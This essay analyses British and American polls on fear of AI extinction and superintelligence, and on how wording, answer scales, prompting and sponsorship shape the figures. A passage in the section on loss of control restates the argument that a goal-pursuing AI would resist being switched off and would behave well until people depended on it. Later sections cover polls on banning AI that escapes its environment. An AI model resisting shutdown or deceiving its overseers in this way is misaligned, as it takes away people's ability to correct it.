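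Many people who are concerned about AI still use it. In YouGov's December research, 34% said they had used AI tools frequently in the past 12 months and another 25% said they had used them occasionally. That is 59% of adults, so if 75% were concerned, at least 34% must have been both users and concerned. Using a chatbot can be consistent with this concern, because one person's use makes almost no difference to whether AI ends the world. But these users' concern is probably milder than the 75% figure suggests.

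### How many are afraid

"Afraid" is a stronger word than "concerned", and fewer people accept it. Between 16 and 22 April 2026, Opinium surveyed 2,000 UK residents aged 16 and over for King's College London, and asked how far they agreed with a series of statements about AI. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) gives these results for the two most relevant statements:

| Answer | "I am afraid of AI" | "AI is positive for humanity" |
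|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 14% | 6% |
| Somewhat agree | 27% | 18% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 28% | 31% |
| Somewhat disagree | 18% | 22% |
| Strongly disagree | 10% | 17% |

41% said they were afraid of AI and 28% said they were not. Only 24% thought AI was positive for humanity, while 39% disagreed. A quarter to a third of respondents chose "neither agree nor disagree", and very few said they did not know. King's College London's commentary mistakenly describes this middle group as answering "don't know", but the chart beside it and King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) give the correct answer.

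Neither statement mentions a particular danger. People may be afraid of AI because of scams, or because they expect to lose their job. In the same survey, 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI. Responses to the statement about humanity are overall judgements. People could reject it because they think AI will make us lonelier and lazier, without having considered extinction. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could accept it and still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%.

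The 41% is still useful as a rough upper limit, because anyone seriously frightened that AI will kill everybody would be unlikely to deny being afraid of AI. So probably no more than about two in five Britons were seriously frightened of extinction in April 2026. The true share was presumably well below that, since people have many other reasons to fear AI. This fits the 29% who had told YouGov in December that they were very concerned.

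These surveys all took place before the warnings of September 2026. After those warnings, YouGov published an article headlined *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

### Why people can worry about something they think unlikely

How worried it makes sense to be depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Someone who thinks there is a 2% chance that AI kills everyone this century would answer "unlikely" if Ipsos asked. But with about 8 billion people in the world, a 2% chance of everyone dying amounts to 160 million expected deaths, which is the number who would die multiplied by the chance that it happens.

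She also thinks there is a 90% chance that faulty AI systems in cars and hospitals will kill 10,000 people over the same period, which makes the expected death toll 9,000. The expected death toll from extinction is nearly 18,000 times higher, so she can call the accidents likely and extinction unlikely, and still worry far more about extinction.

Hardly anyone does this sum before answering a pollster, and worry also depends on things it leaves out, such as how vividly a person can imagine an outcome. The example shows only that her answers are consistent. In the Opinium poll that LBC reported in September 2026, 37% wanted to pause development of the most powerful AI systems until stronger safeguards were in place, and some of them may not have thought disaster likely.

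It is just as consistent to think extinction likely and not worry about it. An 80-year-old who is sure that AI will end humanity in 300 years would tell Ipsos that extinction is likely, but might not be worried. Ipsos' 19% who expected extinction only after their own deaths may include many people who feel this way.

Questions about concern can mix together how likely people think extinction is and how bad they think it would be. A comment in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised YouGov's American question about the end of the human race on these grounds. When asked how concerned they are, some people may take account of how probable they think the event is, while others may report only how terrible it would be. Almost anyone answering in the second way could say they were very concerned about extinction, even if they thought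 the chance was one in a million.

Some of the best British evidence that belief and worry diverge comes from the Diffusion.Au survey, which YouGov carried out in December 2025 and Stone (2026) reports on in *The UK AI Compass*. The survey measured how likely people thought each of 14 specific AI risks was and how concerned they were about it. Loss of privacy, the replacement of low-paid jobs and the manipulation of financial markets scored high on both, while the replacement of high-paid jobs scored low on both.

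Two of the 14 risks, bioweapons and the control of nuclear weapons, are catastrophic. Respondents were highly concerned about both but thought them less likely than the loss of privacy or of low-paid jobs. At least a third were extremely concerned about the nuclear risk. Stone concludes that people distinguish between risks they expect and risks they "fear in the abstract".

That conclusion seems right, but the chart only compares the risks with one another, so most people would not necessarily call a risk on its less likely side unlikely. It also describes the sample as a whole. In principle, the people most concerned about bioweapons could be the same people who thought them likely, while everyone else neither expected nor feared them. Neither item measures belief in extinction itself. Threats to children's safety appeared in the same part of the chart, which suggests that high concern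 and lower perceived likelihood can go together for quite different kinds of harm.

The King's College London survey gives a firmer result about individuals, though it concerns jobs. In the general public sample, 57% thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it created, and 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses, so at least 12% were worried without having said they expected large net losses. Many of them were probably among the 26% who did not know what would happen to jobs. Uncertainty is itself a reason to worry, and 27% of Ipsos' respondents said either that extinction was neither likely nor unlikely or that they did not know.

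A similar calculation for extinction requires more assumptions. In 2023, 54% told Ipsos that extinction was unlikely, and in December 2025, 75% told YouGov they were concerned about a threat to humanity. If the first figure had not changed by then, at least 29% of adults would have held both views. (The share who were very concerned was also 29%, by coincidence.) Opinion may have changed in those two years, but some people must have held both views unless the share who thought extinction unlikely had fallen to 25% or lower, less than half its earlier level.

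Older people may be the clearest example of a group that is more doubtful about extinction but more worried about AI. Ipsos found that people over 65 were more likely than others to call extinction unlikely. Yet in the Diffusion.Au survey, 78% of people aged 55 and over were concerned about the future of AI, compared with 63% of those aged 18 to 24. The two surveys' age groups do not match exactly, and older people may be worrying more about scams and deepfakes than about extinction. Men, by contrast, were more likely than women to call extinction unlikely and, in the Diffusion.Au survey, 10 points less likely to be concerned.

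## What Britons expect of superintelligent AI and loss of control

A person who fears that AI will escape human control has to believe that it could become clever enough to escape, that it would then act against people's wishes, and that nobody could stop it. British pollsters have often asked whether such AI is possible and how dangerous it would be, but they have rarely asked whether people could stop it.

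### Whether machines could outthink people

Public First did the most detailed British research on these questions in the summer of 2023. Dupont (2023) published it for the company on 13 October, about three weeks before the AI Safety Summit. Most of the results come from two waves of Public First's monthly omnibus, an online survey that covers many subjects. The company interviewed 2,012 UK adults between 2 and 8 August and 2,003 between 5 and 7 September. It weighted the responses by age, gender, region and social grade, but not by education.

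Dupont names no outside sponsor, but that doesn't make Public First neutral. The same document argues that superintelligent AI would be extremely dangerous unless its makers took great care over its goals, and it recommends policies to the government.

Public First asked respondents whether each of a list of imagined technologies was possible. The list included a time machine and a perpetual motion machine to test how readily people would say yes to anything. Of the respondents, 65% thought it possible to create a computer program much more intelligent than a human, compared with 17% for a time machine. Nearly half the sample must therefore have accepted the program but not the time machine. Only 29% thought a program could feel emotions, so evidently many respondents imagined a highly intelligent machine without feelings.

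The British public doesn't seem to agree with sceptics about AI risk who argue that human intelligence is already close to the maximum. Public First asked what would happen in the 50 years after somebody built AI as intelligent as a human. A majority called further progress unlikely only when asked about AI 1,000 times as intelligent as the average person.

Answers about timing varied more with how the question was asked. When respondents were given a list of technologies and asked to select every one they thought likely within 30 years, 43% selected a program as intelligent as a human. When Public First asked a different sample directly whether this was likely within 30 years, 72% said it was. Dupont attributes the lower figure to people picking a few examples from a long list and moving on. The 72% may be a little high, because some respondents agree with whatever a pollster suggests. But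 in a third survey, which offered ranges of dates, the median answer was the 2030s, so at least half expected human-level AI by the end of 2039. That is hard to reconcile with only 43% expecting it within 30 years, so the 72% is probably closer to what people thought.

### Whether they would be dangerous

Public First also asked how dangerous each technology would be if it existed. According to Dupont's summary, a majority "by default and unprompted" expected superintelligent AI to be highly dangerous. "Unprompted" is an overstatement, because the pollster had just asked about danger, and "highly" may be too. The clearest percentage Dupont gives is that 70% thought developing AI at least as intelligent as a human in the next few decades would be dangerous, but this figure combines all degrees of danger and is not for superintelligent AI.

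People's views of existing technologies give some idea of how strongly they felt about advanced AI. Among respondents, 68% called nuclear weapons very dangerous, compared with 16% for social media and 3% for 4G. The closest match to advanced AI was nuclear power, which 31% called very dangerous and 27% somewhat dangerous. If the match is good, most people thought advanced AI was dangerous, but only about a third thought it was very dangerous.

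Even the 70% figure depends on the question describing AI as a potential rival to humans. In March 2023, Public First asked 2,000 UK adults whether "advanced AI" would make us safer or less safe, and 32% said safer while 18% said less safe. A more likely reason for the difference than a change in opinion is that "advanced AI" makes people think of better cancer scans, while "at least as intelligent as a human" makes them think of something that might compete with them. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction between the two polls, but such a large change in opinion is implausible because the share of Britons whose first thought about AI was humanity's survival hardly moved over the same summer.

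Public First asked respondents to say in their own words why human-level AI would be safe or dangerous. Dupont reports that they were far more likely to mention its intelligence than unemployment or unfairness. One wrote, "If they have intelligence, then they are smart enough to take over." Several cited the *Terminator* films. Others expected powerful people to use AI for their own advantage. Dupont prints a selection of these answers without percentages, so it is unclear how many respondents had loss of control in mind.

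Public First asked everyone who had rated the danger from advanced AI below 5 out of 10 to explain why, and used a language model to sort their replies. The most common reply was that they weren't sure or were going on instinct. Only about 20% thought advanced AI was impossible or a long way off, and fewer than 1% thought it would be good by nature. Many of the rest trusted people to stay in charge because they thought humans would always prevail or somebody could "shut down AI with the click of a button".

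Many of the doubters therefore accepted that superintelligent AI might be built but disagreed about whether people could control it. Dupont suggests they would become more worried if they knew why an off switch might fail. An AI system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal afterwards. A clever one might behave well until people relied on it as they rely on electricity, when switching it off would no longer be practical. This argument might well convince some doubters, but people going on instinct can be persuaded in either direction, and the replies to it might convince them equally.

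### How a superintelligence would treat people

YouGov asked 2,082 adults in Great Britain how an AI more intellectually capable than even the smartest humans would treat people. In the survey, which YouGov designed itself and ran from 1 to 4 December 2023, 42% expected such an AI to treat people poorly and 15% expected it to treat them well.

Among people who took a side, those who expected AI to treat people poorly outnumbered the optimists by nearly three to one. But 43% of the sample did not take a side, so the pessimists were a minority of adults. "Poorly" could mean anything from rudeness to extermination. For example, an AI system that wrongly refused people mortgages because its owners told it to would be treating them poorly while still under human control.

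YouGov also asked how people would treat an AI that could think or feel like a human being. Only 15% expected people to treat it well and 50% expected them to treat it poorly, although 53% thought we would have at least a fair amount of responsibility to treat human-like AI well. Britons were slightly more pessimistic about how humans would treat AI than about how a superintelligence would treat humans. Some of the 42% who were pessimistic about a superintelligence may have a low opinion of how the strong treat the weak. One of Public First's respondents answered "Just look at humans" when asked why human-level AI would be dangerous.

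In the same survey, YouGov asked how comfortable people were with AI at different levels of intelligence:

| AI's intelligence | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Below the average human | 47% | 38% |
| Human level | 37% | 50% |
| Above the average human | 26% | 60% |

YouGov discusses the bottom row as a result about superintelligence, but the row is about AI more intelligent than the average human, as plenty of people already are. That is a much lower threshold than in the question about how AI would treat humans. Even more respondents might be uncomfortable with AI more intelligent than any living person. Respondents were also more likely to expect human-level AI to make society worse (43%) than better (26%).

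YouGov's two articles about the survey report no question on when superintelligent AI might arrive or whether people could control it. The closest British evidence is Public First's 2024 UK survey, in which 38% of adults thought a superintelligent AI would actively seek to destroy human civilisation and 70% thought it would be used to create new weapons. People seem to find it easier to imagine someone misusing a superintelligence than to imagine it turning on everyone. Still, 38% is a large share for such an extreme outcome, and it implies that these respondents doubted whether people could reliably control a superintelligence.

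In reports of public opinion on AI, "control" can mean government regulation of companies or people's ability to make AI obey them. Diffusion.Au's headline finding from December 2025 was that the British public is worried about AI and "wants it controlled". Its website, *UK AI Compass*, explains that people want "a regulator with teeth". That is government control over companies, which people could want even if they thought AI would never disobey anyone.

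### Whether extinction should be a global priority

When Public First polled Britons on the Center for AI Safety's statement, 48% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and 12% disagreed. Dupont says this varied little between most demographic groups.

Supporters outnumbered opponents by four to one, but 40% of respondents took neither side. The 48% support is consistent with Ipsos's finding a few weeks later that only 19% thought extinction was likely, because people can support the priority while thinking extinction very unlikely.

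Respondents could agree with the statement without weighing it against other priorities. When Public First asked people to choose, from a list, three issues that politicians should be doing more about, only 4% chose regulating new technologies such as AI. Half chose NHS waiting lists, 44% energy bills and 28% the level of immigration. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44% of the sample agreed that extinction from AI should be a global priority but did not put regulating new technology among their top three issues.

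Dupont argues, fairly, that the list sets too high a bar, since scientific progress and racism in society also scored poorly on it. The NHS would keep almost anything abstract out of a top three, and "regulating new technologies" sounds duller than preventing extinction. The 4% shows that hardly anyone would have voted on the issue in 2023, but given the 48%, a government that acted on it would have met little resistance. In the same research, only 3% wanted no new regulation of AI, and 53% wanted strict rules even if these delayed the benefits, although Public First had first shown respondents a list of possible benefits and risks.

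### Biological weapons and answers given after a briefing

Most of Public First's respondents had not heard much about AI and biological weapons. The company asked how familiar they were with concerns about several AI risks, and a majority knew about only one, realistic fake photos and videos. It then asked them to give each risk two scores out of 10, for how likely it was in the next 30 years and how dangerous it would be if it happened.

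Respondents rated fake images as the most likely risk, closely followed by propaganda and mass surveillance. They rated bioweapons developed with advanced AI as the most dangerous. Dupont concludes that the public sees such risks as highly dangerous when informed about them.

The conclusion is true but is weaker evidence about attitudes to AI than it appears, because the danger score measured how bad an event would be if it happened. A new biological weapon would be terrible whether or not AI designed it, so it is unsurprising that people rated it as more dangerous than a fake photograph. The likelihood score is a better measure of whether they believed AI would lead to such weapons, and bioweapons did not rank first on it. The Diffusion.Au survey found a similar split two years later.

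People who had never heard of the risk also learned about it from the questionnaire and rated it moments later. In a hypothetical poll, 30% of people already know about a danger, and 60% of those are alarmed by it. The other 70% have never heard of it, but 80% of them are alarmed after reading a description. The headline figure is 74%, because 0.3 × 60 is 18 and 0.7 × 80 is 56. Yet only 18% of the public was alarmed the day before the poll. The other 56 points reflect real answers, but from people who had not heard of the danger until the poll described it.

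One defence of such questions is that people can have firm values that apply to something they have never heard of. Someone who knows nothing about AI and pathogens may still have settled views about mass death and who should be able to make weapons, and a description lets them apply those views. The answers also help politicians, who want to know how voters will react when a danger reaches the news as well as how they feel beforehand. Dupont uses the results this way, suggesting that alarm could rise very rapidly as the dangers become more concrete.

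But this forecast works only if the briefing resembles what people would later hear, and outside a survey they would hear from both sides. In its own 2024 survey, Public First gave respondents arguments for keeping Britain at the front of AI development and arguments for developing AI responsibly even if China took the lead, and found almost equal agreement with all of them. If it had shown only one set, it could easily have reported strong public backing for the policy that set favoured.

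An answer given after a briefing is therefore a rough forecast of opinion. Poll reports should always show it next to the share of people who had already heard of the subject. A better test would describe the risk to everyone, show a random half the main counterarguments, and check whether people in that half were still alarmed.

All questions about superintelligence have this problem to some degree, because the pollster has to explain what the word means. In 2024 results published by Public First, 40% of UK adults said they had not known that leading AI companies were trying to build a superintelligence, and many of them learned about it from the survey itself.

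### Polls paid for by campaigners

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for legal limits on superintelligent AI, has commissioned several British polls from YouGov. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), published a week before the summit, covers a poll conducted on 18 and 19 October 2023. The poll found that 72% thought public policy should treat AI as a dangerous and powerful technology, and 60% supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI.

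The next poll came closer to the subject of control. YouGov interviewed 2,344 UK adults on 16 and 17 January 2025, and ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) gives the share who would prohibit various kinds of AI:

- 75% would prohibit AI that could break out of its environment, meaning the restricted computer system in which its developers run it.
- 63% would prohibit AI that could repeatedly improve itself.
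- 60% would prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans.

The ban on escape was the most popular, by 12 points. Respondents apparently objected more to AI that disobeys than to AI that is highly intelligent. However, someone who thinks AI could never escape can still support a law against it, since they would expect the law to have no effect. The 75% is evidence of what people would not tolerate, but it does not show how many expect AI to escape.

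ControlAI's summaries paraphrase the poll questions instead of quoting them, which makes the figures harder to interpret. The 2023 summary, for instance, gives 60% as both the share who support a treaty and the share who believe policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging at all. Those are different proposals, and a person could favour a national ban while thinking a treaty hopeless. According to the 2025 summary, 73% favour "halting the quick development of superintelligence", which could mean stopping development or only slowing it down.

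An earlier result suggests that the 73% is better read as support for slowing down. In 2023, 74% wanted policy to prevent AI from *rapidly* acquiring superhuman abilities, while 60% wanted to prevent it from acquiring them at all. Mentioning speed seems to have added about 14 points.

There are good reasons to discount figures like these. A campaign group has no reason to ask a question that might embarrass it, and it can describe the most frightening version of a technology, leave out the benefits, and publish the results as part of a campaign. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025), an article in *TIME*, reports that ControlAI released the 2025 poll alongside a statement from 16 lawmakers who wanted binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The article describes the vast majority of Britons as worried about the safety of new AI systems,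 but the results it gives concern laws and trust in technology bosses. People may support safety tests for AI, as they do for cars, without being especially worried about it.

Groups with other priorities can be selective too. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024) is a press release from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, about Public First's 2024 survey. One of the think tank's analysts wrote the foreword to the survey report. The release reports that 29% expected AI to make things better for them personally and 18% expected it to make them worse. In the same survey, 60% said that trying to create a superintelligence was dangerous, which a group campaigning against superintelligence could have used as its headline.

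In the polls' defence, YouGov conducts the interviews, not the sponsor, and anyone who suspects a loaded question can judge the wording in YouGov's published tables.

That is a good answer to the charge of cheating. A sponsor would also gain very little by repeating a fair question until it got a lucky result. If support for a ban were really 50% and a group paid for four polls of 2,000 people, the highest result would exceed 50% by only about one point on average. Wording matters far more, as the 29-point gap between Public First's two questions about human-level AI shows. Published tables only partly solve this problem, because they show readers the question the sponsor chose but not how people would have answered the one it avoided.

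YouGov's own survey of December 2023, six weeks after ControlAI's first poll, found 60% of respondents uncomfortable with AI more intelligent than the average human. The match with the 60% support for a treaty in ControlAI's polling suggests that the campaigners had not created the public's unease. But one would expect fewer people to want something banned than to feel uncomfortable about it, so ControlAI's wording may have added some support for the ban.

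What a ban would cover seems to matter even more. When Public First asked in 2024 about banning new AI research, only 17% wanted this immediately and 40% called it a bad idea. Most Britons may well support a ban on AI that could outwit them, but it would be wrong to say that they want to stop AI.

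## Why the figures range from under a tenth to three quarters

The table lists the main British results from lowest to highest. The lowest comes from the open question that Rethink Priorities (2024) asked, and the next from the list question in YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023). Quotation marks show exact wording, and the other questions are paraphrased.

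| Type | Question | Pollster | Date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Name three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years" | Rethink Priorities | July–August 2024 | 1,452 | 9% named AI |
| List | Choose up to three likeliest causes of human extinction | YouGov | May–June 2023 | 2,076 | 17% chose AI |
| Likelihood | How likely is AI to lead to the extinction of the human race? | Ipsos | September 2023 | 5,098 | 19% likely |
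| Agreement | "I am afraid of AI" | Opinium | April 2026 | 2,000 | 41% agreed |
| Likelihood | How would an AI more capable than the smartest humans treat people? | YouGov | December 2023 | 2,082 | 42% poorly |
| Agreement | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Public First | Summer 2023 | About 2,000 | 48% agreed |
| Likelihood | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | Public First | September 2026 | Over 2,000 | 55–65% at least moderate |
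| Concern | How concerned are you that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity? | YouGov | December 2025 | About 1,200 | 75% concerned |

*Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report by irtafax, gives a range of 55% to 65% across all six countries in a survey that Public First carried out for the news outlet Politico. Clubic reports that only Germans and Spaniards were well below the French figure of 62%, so the British figure was probably about 60% or higher.

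The polls in the table differ in date, panel and sponsor as well as wording, so a gap between two of them can suggest a cause but not establish it. The evidence is much better when the same people answered both questions, or when a pollster randomly assigned different wordings within one sample. Most evidence of this kind is American.

Survey research on AI generally lacks comparable questions. Dreksler and colleagues drew partly on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. They found too few high-quality tracking studies, which repeat the same questions over time, and too little use of previously tested questions. Their review was largely non-systematic, so they may have missed some good work.

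### Naming, choosing and judging

The first two rows of the table suggest that prompting roughly doubles AI's share, but this is uncertain because the polls had different dates and panels.

In YouGov's poll, 17% chose AI from a list, and three months later 19% told Ipsos that extinction from AI was likely. The figures are probably close because two differences between the questions offset each other. Ipsos asked about AI alone, so respondents couldn't choose nuclear war or climate change instead, which should have made its figure far higher. But the word "likely" excluded people who saw AI as a leading cause of extinction but thought extinction would probably never happen.

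An American poll from April 2023 shows the effect of competition more clearly. YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens about each of nine possible causes of human extinction separately. About two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and the same share about world war. The figure was 46% for AI, 37% for asteroids and 25% for an alien invasion. The nine percentages add up to 418, so the average respondent was concerned about roughly four causes. On the British list in January 2022, people could choose up to three causes and chose about two on average.

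Americans in that poll could express concern about any number of the nine causes, and one in ten were concerned about all of them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper on how campaigners should talk about AI, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) call a version of this problem "top-box inflation", meaning that too many items get high marks when people rate them one at a time. They preferred to make respondents choose between items.

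Both methods can mislead. If someone fears four causes of extinction, a limit of three answers hides one of them. But if they would express concern about almost anything a pollster mentioned, asking about AI separately exaggerates how much AI stands out to them.

### Which outcome, how probable and by when

Among questions about AI alone, the largest gap is 56 points, between Ipsos' 19% and YouGov's 75%. Most of that gap may come from the difference between expecting something and worrying about it.

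The American poll casts doubt on that. YouGov asked the same sample how likely AI was to end the human race and how concerned they were about it. In response, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. Asking about concern instead of likelihood made almost no difference to the total when the outcome stayed the same.

This did not hold for every cause. For example, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about one, perhaps because some believers would welcome it. The AI totals could also match even if many people answered the two questions differently. Still, the result makes it more likely that the milder outcome and the words "could eventually" explain YouGov's high British figure.

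No two British polls differ only in the outcome they ask about. In the closest comparison, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned in April 2023 that AI would end the human race, and 75% of Britons were concerned in December 2025 that it could threaten humanity. Both questions asked about concern, so the 29-point gap fits the idea that people accept "threat" much more readily than "end". But the gap may also reflect differences between the countries and changes in opinion over the more than two and a half years between the polls.

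The effect of "likely" and "could" is easier to show with invented numbers. Suppose 100 people hold these beliefs about the chance that AI will eventually kill everyone:

- 10 think there is no chance.
- 30 think the chance is 1%.
- 25 think it is 10%.
- 20 think it is 30%.
- 15 think it is 60%.

If a pollster asks these 100 people whether extinction is likely, 15 should say yes. If the pollster asks whether there is at least a moderate risk, and people regard a 10% chance as moderate, 60 should say yes. If the question is whether AI could eventually kill everyone, 90 should say yes. The totals differ even though everyone answers honestly and nobody changes their mind. In September 2026, YouGov asked whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic" prospect. In this group, 60 would say yes if people counted a 10% chance as realistic, and 35 would if they didn't.

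Time limits can have just as large an effect. In the American poll, 18% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, while 51% thought so for the next thousand years. These questions covered extinction from any cause, but the same people answered both, so the 33-point gap cannot come from differences in survey date or panel.

A person can answer "unlikely" for the decade and "likely" for the millennium without contradiction. If the chance of extinction is 1% in every decade, the chance of surviving the millennium is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of extinction is about 63%. Neither Ipsos nor YouGov set a time limit in the questions about AI alone.

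### How the answer options shape a headline

Public First's survey for Politico offered five levels of risk that AI would destroy humanity, from none to almost certain destruction. Of 2,064 US adults, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate risk, according to *Poll* (2026), an article in the conservative American outlet The Blaze.

Those answers could support three quite different headlines. 17% of Americans think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 37% see at least a significant risk, and 63% see at least a moderate one. The Blaze reported that more than half believed AI could wipe out humanity. That is defensible because of the word "could", but a reader might easily take it to mean that most Americans expect AI to wipe them out.

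Counting the top three of five options also makes a majority easier to reach. If people chose at random, 60% would land in the top three, compared with 50% who would say yes to a yes-or-no question. So 60% on this scale is weaker evidence of alarm than 60% on a yes-or-no question. The actual totals in the six countries were between 55% and 65%, close to what random choice would produce, but the answers don't appear to be random. In France, 26.6% saw a moderate risk and only 6.3% saw none, whereas random choice would have made those two shares about equal.

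The middle option matters most. Across the six countries, an average of 25.8% chose "moderate", which people may pick because they have considered the danger or because it seems a safe answer when they aren't sure. Ipsos also offered a middle answer, "neither likely nor unlikely", but did not count the 18% who chose it among those who thought extinction likely. Someone with no firm view could therefore have counted as unworried in 2023 and as part of a worried majority in 2026.

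A simpler American question produced a much lower figure than the scale did. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters, polled between 29 May and 3 June 2026, thought extinction from AI likely. Public First's 63% came about three and a half months later. Opinion may have moved after the warnings of September, which came between the two polls, and registered voters are not quite the same population as all adults. But a 36-point rise in one summer would be extraordinary, and the difference between "likely" and "moderate risk" surely accounts for much of the gap.

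Pollsters can also raise or lower a figure by how they treat people with no view. Many people pick a side when there is no middle answer. In Ipsos' poll, 27% chose the middle answer or said they did not know. YouGov reported no middle answer for its question about a threat to humanity, and only about 5% gave no view.

But this cannot explain most of the gap between the two results. Even if all 27% in Ipsos' poll had called extinction likely, the figure would have been 46%, still 29 points below YouGov's.

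### What people read just before answering

YouGov's American polls suggest that reading something alarming just before a question about AI has only a small effect on how much concern people report. In a first poll of 20,810 adults, where an earlier question mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race. A second poll without that lead-in also found 46%.

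That is reassuring, but YouGov changed several things at once. The second poll also asked about extinction in general and about eight other causes. Removing the alarming material may have lowered concern about AI while questions about nuclear weapons and world war raised it, leaving the total where it was. Showing each version to a random half of one sample would have been a better test.

Mentioning a particular cause seems to raise concern. Early in the second poll, before it mentioned any specific cause, 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. If the percentages describe the whole sample, at least 23% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity but had not said they were concerned about humanity ending. YouGov describes this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of treating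 a specific event as more probable than a general one that includes it. People may also have become more worried as they answered more questions. The gap for AI was only 3 points, so naming AI adds much less concern than naming nuclear weapons.

The second poll did include a proper split-sample experiment, on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. YouGov assigned respondents at random to one of three wordings:

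| Wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Technology leaders' warning only | 61% | 19% |
| The warning and critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it tested, but each version went to only about 333 people. The simple formula gives a margin of error of about 7.5 points for the difference between two groups of that size. The experiment could therefore easily have missed an effect of 4 or 5 points, though it is evidence against a very large one.

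Context may have mattered more than wording here. The first poll used the same words as the second version above and found 69% support, 8 points more than the second poll found days later. Chance alone would not usually produce a gap that large. The first poll took place sooner after the open letter calling for a pause, and it asked about the pause earlier in the questionnaire. YouGov's design cannot show which of these made the difference.

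In a much larger experiment, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction changes what people think of AI. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific for three studies in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

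The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about a quarter of the group moving up one step. On a scale from 1 to 10, also used in the third study, it rose by 0.31, about half as much relative to the length of the scale. This rise was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

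That question was poorly worded. It asked participants how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, but AI could be capable of a harm without ever causing it. Hoes and Gilardi noticed that their measure mixed separate ideas, and in the second study they added questions on how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. Their clearest result is therefore that alarming headlines made AI seem more capable of destroying humanity, and it is less clear that the headlines led people to expect this to happen.

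The researchers mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias and misinformation. They found no consistent sign that it does. In the second study, the existential headlines lowered ratings of how significant immediate harms would be by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction. The drop did not recur in the larger third study. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

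In the second study, conducted in May 2024, 1,500 of the 3,000 participants lived in the UK. But Hoes and Gilardi's main results for that study combine them with the Americans, and the clear rise in AI's perceived capability comes from the first and third studies, which were entirely American. British readers would probably react in much the same way, but these results don't show that, or how long the effect lasts. A quarter of a step on a five-point scale is also far too small to explain the gap between Ipsos' 19% and YouGov's 75%.

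### Agreeing with whatever the pollster says

Some respondents tend to agree with any statement they see, which survey researchers call acquiescence. It is especially likely to affect questions that ask whether people agree with a statement, such as Public First's on whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Researchers usually measure it by showing half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose 12% of one half disagree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority, but 25% of the other half agree that it should not be one. Without acquiescence, the two figures should be about the same, so the 13-point difference would suggest that some people were agreeing with whichever statement they saw.

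Public First's research on imagined technologies allows a cruder check, because 17% of respondents said a time machine was possible. Anyone who says yes to everything should be in that group, so such people should make up at most 17% of the sample. If the same limit applied to the question about a global priority, removing all 17 points from the 48% who agreed would still leave 31%, well above the 12% who disagreed.

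The Opinium poll for King's College London supports the same conclusion. Respondents saw both favourable and unfavourable statements about AI, and 41% agreed that they were afraid of it, while 24% agreed that it was positive for humanity. People who agree with every statement would raise both figures equally, so they cannot explain the gap.

Neither check would catch people who agree only when they have no opinion. They might reject a time machine, which they know to be science fiction, but agree with a serious-sounding statement about extinction. So acquiescence could still add several points to some results. It is less of a worry for Ipsos' question, which asked people to judge likelihood rather than accept a statement.

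### Whether people hold these opinions at all

A sceptic could go further and argue that most people have barely thought about extinction from AI and have no settled view on it, so they make up an answer when a pollster asks, and the figures vary as a result. Thomas Dietterich complained in Scientific American that asking AI researchers about extinction promotes the idea of it. That complaint would apply even more to people who have never considered the question.

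Some of the evidence fits this view. Few Britons claim to understand AI well. In Jain's American poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but more than nine in ten of them (25% of all voters) left AI out of their top two issues. It is hard to believe that all of them meant their answer about extinction when they considered at least two other issues more important.

Some respondents may have expected extinction centuries from now, though, and others may have thought politicians could do nothing about it. They could also choose only two issues, so anyone struggling with rent and medical bills would already have used both.

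Trippenbach and colleagues tested whether messages about AI would move people to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, while messages about existential risk came last. Even among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth out of six.

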